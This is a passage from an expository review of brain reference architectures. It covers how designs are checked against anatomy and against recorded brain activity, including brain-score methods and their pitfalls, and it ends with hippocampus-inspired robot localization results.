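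Describing the wiring by the rules that grow it would still leave its function underdetermined. A rule that explains how an axon reaches its target doesn't specify what signal the axon carries, and a shorter description of the wiring is compatible with the same functions as the longer one. The rules also can't include what an animal learns after birth, so for a circuit whose function depends mainly on learning, a designer would need to know how its synapses change with experience and what experience it gets.

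In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, the neurobiologist Robin Hiesinger accepts that the information needed to grow a brain is small compared with a full description of the result. But he argues that nobody can predict the result from that information without going through the growth. If he is right, researchers who knew every developmental rule would still have to simulate an embryo to find out what the rules build. Hiesinger suggests that engineers will need to include both growth and evolution to get close to human-like intelligence, which would mean giving up the idea of a finished design that programmers can follow part by part.

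## How a design is checked against anatomy

Designers of a brain reference architecture (BRA) use published papers to draw a wiring map, use the map to draw a component diagram, and write software from the diagram. Developers check how closely the software matches the diagram, which Yamakawa calls fidelity. Reviewers check the diagram against the map (consistency) and the map against the papers (authenticity). They also judge whether the components could perform the brain region's function (functionality). Adequacy, the general term for a BRA's agreement with neuroscience, covers authenticity, consistency and functionality.

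Checking each stage separately helps to locate a mistake. If a robot built from a BRA keeps turning the wrong way, the programmer may have departed from the diagram, the diagram may contain a link that the brain lacks, or the map may repeat an error from a paper. But each check compares a stage only with the one before it, so if a paper reports a projection that doesn't exist, the map, diagram and software can all pass their checks and still include it.

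### The criteria

For authenticity, every new circuit and connection needs direct or indirect support from neuroscience. Yamakawa usually requires at least one peer-reviewed article. This is a weak requirement, because a single tractography study could meet it, and such studies produce false connections.

In 2021, Yamakawa required three kinds of consistency: the links in the diagram had to match the anatomy, the components had to behave as physiological findings suggest, and the whole process had to fit what physiologists know about how the region reaches its goal. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's guide for contributors keeps only the structural requirement that every element of the diagram correspond to a structure in the map, which may be one the contributor only plans to register. Yamakawa and colleagues likewise describe the check as confirming that the map includes the structure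 used in the diagram.

Functionality requires that the components can achieve the region's goal through their connections alone. A design for path integration would fail if it needed a signal for the direction the animal was facing and no component supplied one.

### Submission and review

Contributors submit designs through BRAES (2023), the Brain Reference Architecture Editorial System, a website that opened in February 2023. A full submission contains the spreadsheet and separate drawings of the wiring map, the component diagram and the function realization graph (FRG). The Initiative strongly recommends running its review tool on the spreadsheet before submitting, because the same automatic review runs as soon as the data arrive.

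The tool is a script that checks for mechanical faults and reports each one with a numbered error code. It flags two circuits with the same identifier, a reference that doesn't lead to a registered publication, and a supporting quotation of fewer than ten words. It also reports an error for any link in the component diagram that has no matching projection in the map.

A manager then invites a human reviewer by email. Yamakawa (2022), in *BRA Data Review Manual*, tells reviewers not to contact contributors directly, and the report form has a box for comments that only the manager sees. For each connection, the reviewer opens the cited paper and looks for the quoted sentence. Code 273 means the sentence isn't there, and code 274 means it doesn't establish the projection, as when it mentions only that two regions are active during movement. Reviewers also look for circuits that seem to be existing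 ones under new names, which a script would easily miss.

The reviewer judges functionality by reading the explanations in the FRG. One code is for an explanation that cites no earlier theory or working example, and another is for a capability that doesn't meet the requirement even when the reviewer considers what the signals mean. A language model also assesses the explanations, and Yamakawa lists the skills that each assessment needs. Judging whether a computation produces a capability requires only an understanding of information processing, and a language model can probably do this well. Judging whether the capability supports a requirement also requires domain knowledge, including facts about the circuit that the explanation may leave out.

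This part of the review deals with written explanations, so a design can pass without anyone simulating it. A contributor could explain convincingly that reciprocal inhibition selects the stronger of two actions, and the finished circuit could still fail to select one because the inhibition is too weak.

The contributor finally learns whether the design is accepted, conditionally accepted or rejected. BRAES publishes accepted designs under an open licence, and the Initiative encourages contributors to correct and resubmit the others.

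### A design with six links

Suppose a contributor designs a system that learns which of two levers to press and hesitates when the choice is close. The system uses a simplified basal ganglia loop that includes the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr), which carries some of the basal ganglia's output to the rest of the brain. The substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc) calculates the prediction error from signals that come from outside the design. The evidence in the table is invented for this example.

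| Link | Signal | Published evidence | First automatic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensory cortex to striatal matrix | Current situation | Direct | Match |
| 2. Striatal matrix to SNr | Values of both levers | Direct | Match |
| 3. SNr to thalamic relay cells | Chosen lever | Direct | Match |
| 4. SNc to striatal matrix | Prediction error | Direct | Match |
| 5. Thalamic relay cells to layer 5 of motor cortex | Chosen lever | A projection from the thalamus to the motor cortex | Error |
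| 6. Striatal matrix to layer 5 of motor cortex | Values of both levers | None | Error |

Links 1 to 4 pass the automatic check, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the cited papers support them.

Link 5 fails at first because the map has an arrow only between the larger regions. The contributor can add the narrower link, put a "<" sign at each end, and name the regions that appear in the paper. The tool returns codes 213 and 235 if the names are missing, and passes the link once they are added. The reviewer then checks whether the paper supports a projection from the thalamus to the motor cortex, because code 274 applies to the regions as the paper names them. The paper supports this projection, but nobody has shown that the relay cells reach layer 5. If the map divided the thalamus into three cell groups and the motor cortex into four, the paper would be compatible with 12 narrower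 links but would establish only that at least one exists. The link's credibility rating should therefore be lower.

Link 6 produces code 418, which means the diagram has an output with no projection behind it. If the contributor deletes the link, the motor cortex no longer receives the values of the levers and can't hesitate when those values are close. The design then satisfies authenticity but fails on functionality. The contributor can instead register the link as "makeshift". The tool should now find a match in the map, but it also raises code 254, which refers the link to an editor for expert judgement. If the editor agrees, the design enters the database with one link that has no anatomical evidence, and this is visible in the record.

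### Comparing software with the design

Software built from a sound diagram may still not follow it. Yamakawa notes that machine-learning components often behave somewhat differently than their designers intended, and quickly become harder to control when several are combined. He proposes four measures of fidelity.

Structural similarity compares the connections in the software with the wiring map. Yamakawa doesn't give a formula, but one simple score would be the share of the software's links that also appear in the map. If the programmer builds all six links of the lever system and the map contains five, the score is 83%. Registering link 6 as makeshift raises it to 100%, although neither the software nor anyone's knowledge of the brain has changed. The score also ignores connections that the software leaves out. If anatomists had documented ten projections among these circuits, the software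 would be missing half of them without any reduction in its score.

Functional similarity measures whether a component behaves as the diagram specifies while the system performs a task. Timing matters because if the SNc component calculates the right prediction error but sends it one step late, the actor will assign the credit to its next action.

For activity reproducibility, developers compare the component with recorded neural activity, such as the burst that dopamine neurons fire after an unexpected reward.

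The last measure is the performance of the whole system. Performance alone is weak evidence of fidelity, since a program with a list of right answers could perform well without resembling a brain. It does show whether the components can do the job once connected, which the functionality review assumes without testing. Yamakawa considers performance and structural similarity easy to apply to a complete program, and recommends functional similarity and activity reproducibility for testing single components as well.

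Yamakawa also suggests disabling part of the software and comparing the result with a brain injury or a mental illness. Yamakawa and colleagues included such simulated damage in BITS, their 2025 framework for building and testing brain-like software. In the lever system, a developer could remove the SNc component after training. Without prediction errors, the system would keep its old preference even if the reward moved to the other lever. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons in the SNc, can also have trouble learning from rewards. But their most obvious symptoms include slow movement and tremor, whereas the damaged software would press the lever as quickly as before. This difference would suggest that dopamine does something the design leaves out, an omission a developer might never notice while the intact system was learning normally.

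A successful damage test is harder to interpret. Injuries rarely affect only one circuit, and a brain reorganises itself afterwards in ways that the software may not. Different faults can also produce the same symptom, as they did in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied.

### Agreement by construction

A component diagram that matched the anatomy would be impressive if the designer had drawn it without looking at the anatomy. Six circuits have 30 possible one-way links between them. If the anatomical map contains ten of these, six links chosen at random would all be on the map about once in 2,800 attempts.

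But contributors normally have the map when they create the diagram, and the Initiative's guide instructs them to reuse its structure, with circuits as components and projections as links. A diagram made this way will pass the structural check whatever functions its components are given. If a contributor swapped the functions of the striatal matrix and the thalamus, the tool would find the same matches. The functionality review might catch the swap.

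The check still catches links that the contributor misremembered, and it stops a design from drifting away from the map as people revise it. But it isn't independent evidence for the design, because the contributor used the same anatomy to build it. Contributors could get some independent evidence by building a design from half of the known projections and testing whether it correctly predicts the others.

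The function-oriented version of SCID still has some of this problem, because its users divide up the functions again whenever the mapping to brain regions fails, and each new attempt could fit by luck. If an arbitrary set of functions had a 20% chance of fitting the brain's wiring, a designer who tried five independent sets would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one that fit.

### Provisional and missing anatomy

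Makeshift entries weaken the constraint further, because contributors can invent both the circuit a signal comes from and the link it travels along. The tool refers these entries to an editor too, so the system's strictness depends largely on that editor's judgement.

Banning makeshift entries could rule out correct designs, because a correct design can need a projection that nobody has reported. The spreadsheet has no field for unsuccessful searches, so a missing link can mean either that anatomists looked for the projection and found nothing or that they never looked. If a map contained only the 82% of important connections that Ashihara's software found, and the gaps were random, the chance that it included every link in a correct six-link design would be 0.82⁶, or about 30%. With 30 links, the chance would be below 0.3%. Large designs will probably need provisional links even when they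 are right, and any rule loose enough to admit those designs will also admit some wrong ones.

Designs that contradict one another can pass too, as Yamakawa intends. For example, a designer could cite published projections for either of the two rival mappings of the critic. If three designs for the same region contradict one another, at least two are wrong, even if all three pass.

A pass therefore means that a reviewer found published support for the links the contributor didn't mark as provisional, and found the explanation of the mechanism reasonable. This helps a programmer who would otherwise not know which links are guesses, but it doesn't show how likely the brain is to work this way.

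### Reviewer agreement and error rates

No published study appears to have measured how often reviewers of BRA data agree with one another or how many mistakes they miss. A simple percentage of agreement could be misleading. Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of the links at random would agree on 90.5% of all links (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). A useful study would have to report how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance.

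Missed errors would be easier to measure, at least for authenticity. The Initiative could add 20 false links to a submission, each citing a real paper that doesn't support it, and count how many the reviewers catch. Errors of function would be harder to measure, because nobody knows the true function of most brain circuits.

Brain emulation researchers have dealt with a similar difficulty by using artificial circuits. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, presented at a neuroscience conference in 2025, provides simulated brain data from circuits whose structure and function are fully known. Participants try to reconstruct the circuit from the data. Carboncopies then compares the reconstruction's behaviour with the original's, which it considers the most important test. It also returns a structural similarity score and a list of the changes that would correct the wiring.

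The Initiative could test its own review in much the same way, by having several contributors diagram the components of an artificial circuit and sending the diagrams to reviewers who don't know the right answer. The share of wrong diagrams that the reviewers accept would directly measure how often a mistaken design passes.

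## How a design is tested against recorded brain activity

Reviewers can use anatomy to confirm that a projection joins two circuits, but not to determine what signal it carries. That requires recordings of brain activity. With these, a designer could catch a mistake like the one in some of Lappalainen and colleagues' fly models, where the T4c cell responds to motion in the opposite direction from the real cell. Yamakawa lists this kind of comparison as one of the measures of fidelity and calls it activity reproducibility.

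Neuroscientists have two methods that a designer could use. One compares whole architectures to find which pattern of connections best explains how activity in several brain regions changes over time. The other compares the internal signals of a working network with recordings from brains that received the same input.

### Comparing whole architectures

The most ambitious test of the first kind began with the Common Model of Cognition, a theory from psychology and AI. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published it in 2017 as a summary of what researchers had learned from decades of work on cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar. The model has five components: perception, action, working memory, long-term memory, and procedural memory, which stores how to do things. They didn't propose it as a map of the brain, so it could have failed to match recorded brain activity.

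Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including all three of the model's originators, tested its fit to brain activity in 2021. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, with scans of 200 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data. A companion study, *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* (Sibert, Hake and colleagues, 2021), describes the six tasks. Participants judged emotional faces, made choices that won or lost rewards, and answered questions about stories and arithmetic. They also worked out rules relating sets of objects, watched shapes that seemed to interact socially, and compared each item in a series with the one two steps earlier.

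Stocco and colleagues matched each component to a brain region. Working memory went to the prefrontal cortex, long-term memory to the temporal lobe, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, and perception and action to sensory and motor areas. They then used dynamic causal modelling, a method for estimating how activity in one region affects activity in another. In its simplest form, the equation is:

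dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y lists the activity of the five regions, and x shows which task events are happening. The table A gives the strength of each connection between regions, and C gives the direct effect of each event. An architecture determines which entries in A can be nonzero. Suppose prefrontal activity rises by 1 unit and the link to the motor area has a strength of 0.5. Motor activity then starts to rise at 0.5 units per second. If the architecture lacks this link, motor activity can rise only when the signal arrives by another route, so the timing differs. The software converts the simulated activity into the blood-oxygen signal a scanner would measure, then adjusts the strengths to match the real scan as closely as possible.

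The method can't discover an architecture, only rank the ones that researchers enter. Stocco and colleagues entered the Common Model and six rivals built from the same five regions:

| Architecture | How the regions connect |
|---|---|
| Common Model | Roughly, the prefrontal cortex exchanges signals with the other four regions, and perception also has a direct link to action |
| Hub-and-spoke, three versions | One region exchanges signals with the other four, which have no links among themselves. The hub is the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe |
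| Hierarchical, three versions | Signals move in stages from perception to action, with the basal ganglia early, in the middle or late |

An architecture with more connections can fit almost any data better, so the comparison penalises complexity. Stocco and colleagues then estimated how likely each architecture was to best explain any one participant's brain activity, allowing for the best architecture to differ between people. The Common Model beat all six rivals in every area of thinking they examined.

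Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, repeated the comparison with scans of 168 people who were lying still with no task. The Common Model again fit best, and its estimated connection strengths were similar to those during tasks. The odds in its favour against every rival exceeded 10²⁵⁰ to 1. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same architecture and multiplies the odds from all the participants together, so average odds of about 31 to 1 per person are enough to produce that figure. When Sibert and colleagues allowed different people to have different architectures, as in the 2021 study, the probability that the Common Model was the most common best fit was 96.4%.

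The choice of architectures to compare also limits the result. Five regions have 20 possible one-way links, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, architectures, and the researchers compared seven. The Common Model differs from the prefrontal hub by roughly one link, so its better performance in that comparison is mostly evidence for a direct route from perception to action. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge that it is only the best of the models tested so far. They also cite a separate attempt to infer the connections from the data without choosing an architecture first. The inferred connections resembled the Common Model more than any of the alternatives, which somewhat reduces the concern about which architectures were compared.

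A more serious criticism came from *Less Than the Sum of its Parts* (Steffen and Sibert, 2025), which repeated the comparison with 100 people doing the social task. The Common Model won again. Steffen and Sibert then checked how well it predicted each region, which researchers don't usually do, by comparing its prediction with a flat line at the region's average activity.

| Region's role | People for whom the Common Model beat a flat line, out of 100 |
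|---|---|
| Perception | 94 |
| Working memory | 54 |
| Action | 45 |
| Procedural memory | 9 |
| Long-term memory | 5 |

The model beat the flat line in all five regions for only two people, and in no region for four people. The rival architectures performed almost the same, and two of them did very slightly better on average. So one model clearly won the overall comparison even though all of them were about equally poor at predicting individual regions.

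This particularly weakens the comparison with the hierarchical rivals, which differ from one another only in the position of the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to scan. If the scans contain hardly any task-related signal from that region, they provide little evidence of its position, although the timing of activity in neighbouring regions might still give some indication. Steffen and Sibert don't think their findings invalidate the earlier results. But they note that the Common Model has slightly more connections than its rivals, and that nobody has checked whether the complexity penalty works properly when some regions fit badly. They suggest adding randomly connected models with as many links as the Common Model to the comparison. If those also beat the rivals, the Common Model's advantage comes from its size.

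Designers could also use this method to test one detail of an architecture. Sibert and colleagues used the task scans to compare three versions of the Common Model. In one, the basal ganglia act directly on the prefrontal cortex. In another, they act as a gate, controlling how strongly other regions influence the prefrontal cortex. The third version has both effects, and it fitted best in all six tasks. The second-best version varied by task. Activity data can help distinguish a direct effect from a gate, which an ordinary wiring map doesn't do.

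A brain reference architecture, however, is much more detailed than these models. The scans divide the brain into cubes 2 millimetres across. Each cube can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons of many types, while a uniform circuit contains only one type. Dynamic causal modelling also becomes impractical as the number of components grows. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* concludes that researchers will need other methods even for an expanded Common Model. At present, this approach could test the broad layout of a whole-brain design but not most of its links.

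### How a brain score is computed

The second method starts with a network that already runs. Researchers show the same images or text to the network and to people or animals, and record both. They then fit a regression, a formula that predicts the activity at one recording site as a weighted sum of the signals in one layer of the network:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the network's signals. Researchers use regression on part of the data to find the weights w and the constant b that bring ŷ as close as possible to the recorded activity y, then use them to predict the rest. The raw score for that site is the correlation r between the predicted and recorded activity on this held-out part.

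Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input. Researchers correct for this by repeating each input many times, splitting the repetitions into two halves, and measuring the correlation h between the average responses in each half. A standard formula estimates the reliability ρ of the full set, and a second one corrects the score:

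ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

noise-corrected correlation = r / √ρ

For example, if the two halves have a correlation of 0.47, the reliability is 0.94/1.47, or about 0.64, and its square root is 0.8. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so the network accounts for 16% of all the variation at this site but 25% of the part that any model could explain. Researchers usually summarise the results over many sites and report the layer with the highest score.

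*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius et al., 2018) turned this into a public ranking of image-recognition networks. Each network's score combined how well it predicted neural activity in two visual areas of the macaque brain with how closely its errors matched those of primates. Networks that recognised images more accurately generally scored higher, but the relationship weakened among the most accurate ones. DenseNet-169 ranked first, with CORnet-S and ResNet-101 close behind. Engineers had designed DenseNet and ResNet to classify photographs, without trying to follow the brain's anatomy.

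CORnet-S is the exception, since its four parts correspond to four areas of the primate visual system. *Brain-Like Object Recognition* later put it at the top of the ranking, even though it was much shallower than most competitors. When its designers varied the circuitry, recurrence (connections that return signals to an earlier point) was the best predictor of the score. This is evidence that a structural feature borrowed from the brain can raise the score, but DenseNet scored well without the brain's layout, so that layout isn't required.

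### What simple features can explain

The strongest claims based on brain scores concern language. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, scored highest, and in one dataset it accounted for all the variation that any model could explain. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to score higher. Even untrained networks did surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer design itself might be brain-like.

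Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, traced much of this to how researchers had divided the data. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner. Brain activity changes slowly, so the scan for one sentence resembles the scans for its neighbours, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. The 2021 study had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets. If the first and third sentences of a passage are in the training set and the second is in the test set, a model can predict the second scan just by identifying which passage the sentence came from.

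To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no language at all. It gave every passage its own code and gave neighbouring sentences similar codes. With shuffled data, it outscored GPT2-XL. They then calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success the simple model could account for:

share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_GPT2-XL

R² measures how much smaller a model's squared prediction errors are than those from always guessing the average. If GPT2-XL had an R² of 0.05, the simple model 0.06, and the two together 0.07, GPT2-XL would add only 0.01 to the simple model. The simple model would therefore account for the other 0.04, or 80%, of GPT2-XL's R². The actual figures were about 82% in one experiment and 63% in the other.

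When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages out of the training data, the timing model became useless and GPT2-XL's score fell. The layers that had done best with shuffled data now tended to do worst. Untrained GPT2-XL explained no brain activity beyond what each sentence's length and position in the passage already explained. An untrained network can encode both, because it marks the position of every word and because adding up the signals from more words tends to give a larger total. The untrained model's score was therefore not evidence that transformers work like brains.

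Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to all three datasets, without shuffling:

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's success they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people reading passages, fMRI | Position, word rate, and a fixed code for each word | Over 85% |
| Five people reading sentences, electrodes on the brain | Position and word rate | Over 80% |
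| Five people listening to stories, fMRI | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

The results were similar for three other language models. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared once Hadidi and colleagues left out the simplest models, which give a word the same code in every context.

Rankings of architectures also depended on how sentences were represented. In the passage-reading data, Hadidi and colleagues compared transformers that read only from left to right with those that use words on both sides. When they represented each sentence by the network's signals at its last word, left-to-right models scored significantly better in 51% of comparisons. When they averaged or added the signals across the whole sentence, the figure fell below 10%. Anyone who uses brain scores to choose between architectures should therefore check that the same one still scores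 best after such changes.

These findings don't discredit all brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues found that only one of 28 language studies based on other recordings had shuffled its data. Studies with more people and longer stories often find that better next-word predictors have higher scores. The "simple" features may not always be trivial. Activity at many of the electrodes rises during a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, so the score of a feature that records only word position may reflect linguistic processing.

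Training also affects the score. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* reports scores for 32 architectures at many stages of training. Untrained networks scored above chance, but their average fMRI correlation was only 0.019, which corresponds to less than 0.04% of the variation. Scores generally rose as the networks got better at predicting words. A designer comparing two architectures would have to train them equally well, or the difference in scores might reflect training more than structure.

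### Whether prediction shows a shared mechanism

Better statistics would remove the timing problem, but a network could still predict brain activity without working as the brain does, as Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape and surface texture go together, so a network that responds to texture can predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape. Experimenters can separate the two with a picture of a cat that has an elephant's skin. People usually call it a cat, while standard image networks often classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely more on controlled experiments like this, which change one feature at a time, and less on scores from large collections of natural images.

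Language researchers have found a similar gap between predicting brain activity and sharing the brain's goal. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) used recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. For each of five language models, it compared the words that mattered most for predicting brain activity with those that mattered most for predicting the next word, and found little overlap. Next-word prediction relied more on grammar and the most recent words, while brain prediction relied more on meaning and the progress of the story. So a model trained to predict words can predict brain activity well because it also learns information about meaning, even if the brain isn't mainly predicting words.

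Readers are most likely to mistake a good fit for evidence of shared anatomy when researchers find structure inside a network. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, grouped the artificial neurons of BERT and three Llama models by their responses to a story, then used those response patterns to predict fMRI activity in 59 listeners. Different groups predicted activity in different combinations of known brain networks, and Sun and colleagues call this a brain-like organisation. But the match is between patterns of activity over time, so two groups of artificial neurons could show it without being connected as the corresponding brain networks are. Nobody had used those networks to design the models.

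Image networks such as DenseNet also score well without an anatomical design, so a high score can't show that a system's architecture follows the brain's. It shows that a regression can reconstruct some of the brain's activity from information in the system. A design with the correct wiring could also score badly if its programmers trained it poorly or gave it the wrong connection strengths, so a low score doesn't show that the wiring is wrong.

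Supporters of brain scores can reply that current models score well only by a lenient standard. In 2025, Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed a stricter one, the NeuroAI Turing test. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The new test also requires the model's internal activity to be as similar to a brain's as one brain's activity is to another's. For example, if one monkey's neural activity predicts another's with a score of 0.8, a network that scores 0.6 fails.

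This gives researchers a sensible target and would stop them from treating any score above chance as a success. But it only partly answers Bowers and colleagues. If the test uses ordinary photographs, a network might match the brain on all of them and still differ on the cat with an elephant's skin. The test also compares activity, not wiring, so passing it wouldn't show that a network has the brain's architecture.

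The dispute has become more pressing as companies train models directly on brain recordings. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduced Meta's TRIBE v2 in March. The model uses more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people and can predict responses to new stimuli in people who were not in its training data. According to The Transmitter's November report, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on similar models. The report also covers a published debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

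Ellie Pavlick of Brown University objected in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "You can't explain one black box with another black box". Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but thinks researchers can learn from them by altering them and observing the effects, as biologists do with laboratory animals. This is more promising than ranking them, since an artificial network is much easier to take apart than a brain.

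The most useful feature of the brain reference architecture format may be that it limits the regression's freedom to fit the data. GPT2-XL has 1,600 signals in each layer, and one of the passage-reading experiments had only 384 sentences, so the regression had more weights to set than scans to learn from. A component diagram specifies in advance which circuit each component should match and what the component's signal means. In the rat example, the dopamine component produces an error of 0.6 after an unexpected reward and −0.46 when an expected reward doesn't arrive. To compare these numbers with real dopamine neurons, a developer needs to fit only two values, a baseline firing rate and a scale, so a good match would be hard to attribute to a flexible regression.

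The developer should also check whether other components predict the dopamine neurons' activity equally well. If the component for action values does, the recordings don't support how the design divides up functions. Choosing situations in which rival designs make different predictions would also help. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses this approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). For example, rival accounts of the cortical column make different predictions for a sound that the listener fully expects. To test them, experimenters would have to record from identified cell types in particular layers, which they can do in mice but only rarely in people.

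## What has been built from brain-based designs

Developers need a running program before they can compare a design with recordings. If they wrote a learning module for every component in the diagram and connected them all at once, any fault would be hard to trace.

### Starting with rules

To avoid this, Yamakawa recommends stub-driven development. A stub is a simple stand-in for an unfinished component. Programmers first build the entire system from stubs that follow fixed rules and don't learn. Once that version works, they replace the stubs with learning modules one at a time, and the system should gradually come to behave as the component diagram specifies.

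In the two-lever system, the stub for the substantia nigra pars compacta could be a single line of code that calculates the prediction error, and the stub for the sensory cortex could read the state of the levers from the simulator. If a programmer replaces the sensory stub with a network that has to recognise the levers in a camera image, and the system starts pressing at random, the new network is the likely cause because everything else worked before the change. If the programmer had connected learning modules for all six circuits at once, the fault could be in any of the six or in the interaction between any of the 15 pairs.

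A version made only of stubs tests whether the components could do the job if each behaved as designed, which reviewers otherwise judge from written explanations. It doesn't show that a learning module could acquire the same behaviour from experience. Some stubs are much harder to write than others. One line of code can compute a prediction error, but programmers have never had much success writing rules for recognising objects, so a stub for the higher visual areas would probably have to get its answers from the simulator.

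### Merging two programs

A component diagram describes how a brain region does a particular job, so a program built from it usually does only that job. Yamakawa wants a general system to apply what it learns in one task to another, and proposes doing this by merging programs that model the same circuits.

Yamakawa's example has two programs. The first takes in information through component A and produces its output through component E, while the second uses B and F. Suppose that the first robot looks at a room and says its name, and the second senses its wheels turning and steers back to its charger. If two teams write these programs independently, one might put a large neural network in the middle and the other a table of coordinates, and no part of one would correspond to a part of the other. If both teams follow the same wiring map, each program has a component for circuit C and another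 for circuit D, which might be two parts of the hippocampus:

First program: A → C₁ → D₁ → E

Second program: B → C₂ → D₂ → F

Merging the two programs reduced their eight components to six. A and B both send signals to a single C, which passes its output to a single D, which serves both E and F. The robot could then use its wheel movements to work out where it was and name a room it had entered in the dark, which neither program could do alone.

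Yamakawa suggests two ways to merge the versions of C. Developers can keep the one with the higher fidelity rating, or write a new algorithm that combines the strengths of both. Keeping one is easier, but it can fail. Suppose C₁ represents a room by its appearance and C₂ by coordinates. If developers keep C₁ because it has the higher rating, the steering component may no longer get the coordinates it needs to guide the robot to its charger.

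Yamakawa accepts that components for the same circuit may perform different functions in different diagrams. Developers therefore have to find a single function that serves both tasks. Finding one provides some evidence that the real circuit performs that function, because the circuit has to serve every task the animal uses it for.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated this kind of merging. In 2021, Yamakawa described it as a plan for the near future. According to the University of Tokyo's account of the roadmap, merging and tuning are expected to become the main work only after developers have a first version of the whole-brain software.

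### A hippocampal design

Among designs based on brain reference architectures (BRAs), those modelled on the hippocampus and its surroundings have come closest to usable software. In 2021, Akira Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa described one such design in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*. A probabilistic generative model is a mathematical description of how hidden causes produce observations. For a robot, the hidden cause could be its position, and the observations could be its camera images. The model predicts what the robot should see from each position, and the robot uses these predictions to infer its position from what it sees. Roboticists already use such models for simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while tracking its own position on it.

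These models are hard to match to a brain because their arrows run from causes to observations and can't form a loop, while the hippocampus contains several loops. Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa assign every projection to one of two processes, generating predictions or inferring causes. If an arrow would close a loop, they point it to the next time step. In the neocortex, they follow theories such as predictive coding, assigning projections down the hierarchy to generating predictions and projections up it to inferring causes.

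Elsewhere, designers have more freedom. Where neuroscientists don't know enough to decide, Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa choose whatever makes engineering sense.

They ran no new simulations for this design, but argued that it could work because it extends existing SLAM methods. By 2023, a larger group had written a conference paper, included in the University of Tokyo's publication list, on implementing and testing a hippocampus-based model.

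### A robot that loses its place

Nakashima, Otake and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization*, applied this line of work to the kidnapped robot problem. For example, a robot has correctly located itself in the kitchen when someone picks it up and puts it down in the bedroom. The robot must then detect that its position estimate is wrong and find its new position.

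The standard method, Monte Carlo localization (MCL), represents the possible positions with a cloud of guesses called particles. Nakashima and colleagues used 2,000. As the robot moves, the program moves each particle in the same way and then updates its weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the sensor reading at that position

If all 2,000 particles are in the kitchen, a reading that fits the bedroom perfectly makes no difference, because the bedroom has no particles to gain weight. Suppose a second program replaces 500 of the particles with guesses in the bedroom, and the reading has a probability of 0.8 in the bedroom and 0.1 in the kitchen. The bedroom particles then have a total weight of 500 × 0.8 = 400 and the kitchen particles 1,500 × 0.1 = 150, so the probability that the robot is in the bedroom rises to 400/550, or about 73%.

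Nakashima and colleagues' system works in much this way, drawing 75% of its particles from MCL and 25% from a neural network. MCL represents the medial entorhinal cortex and uses wheel movements, a laser range sensor and a floor plan supplied in advance. The network represents both the hippocampus and the lateral entorhinal cortex, to which they assign the processing of camera images.

The network has two versions. Model 1 represents the hippocampus with a single variable, while Model 2 uses two. One carries information from each moment to the next and represents CA3, which projects back to itself, and the neighbouring dentate gyrus. The other combines the camera image with the estimated position and represents CA1.

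They trained the networks on about six hours of driving in one simulated home and three hours in another, without any kidnappings. They then ran four kidnapping scenarios 20 times each. A run counted as a recovery if the estimate came within half a metre and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the truth at least once. Besides MCL, they tested a variant called EMCL, which spreads the particles out when the sensor readings stop fitting the estimate. The table shows how often each method recovered and the average number of steps it took.

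| Scenario | MCL | EMCL | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First home, A | Never | Never | Never | 45%, 18 steps |
| First home, B | Never | Never | Never | 100%, 33 steps |
| Second home, A | Never | 5%, 132 steps | Never | 100%, 36 steps |
| Second home, B | 5%, 100 steps | 65%, 101 steps | 45%, 101 steps | 100%, 18 steps |

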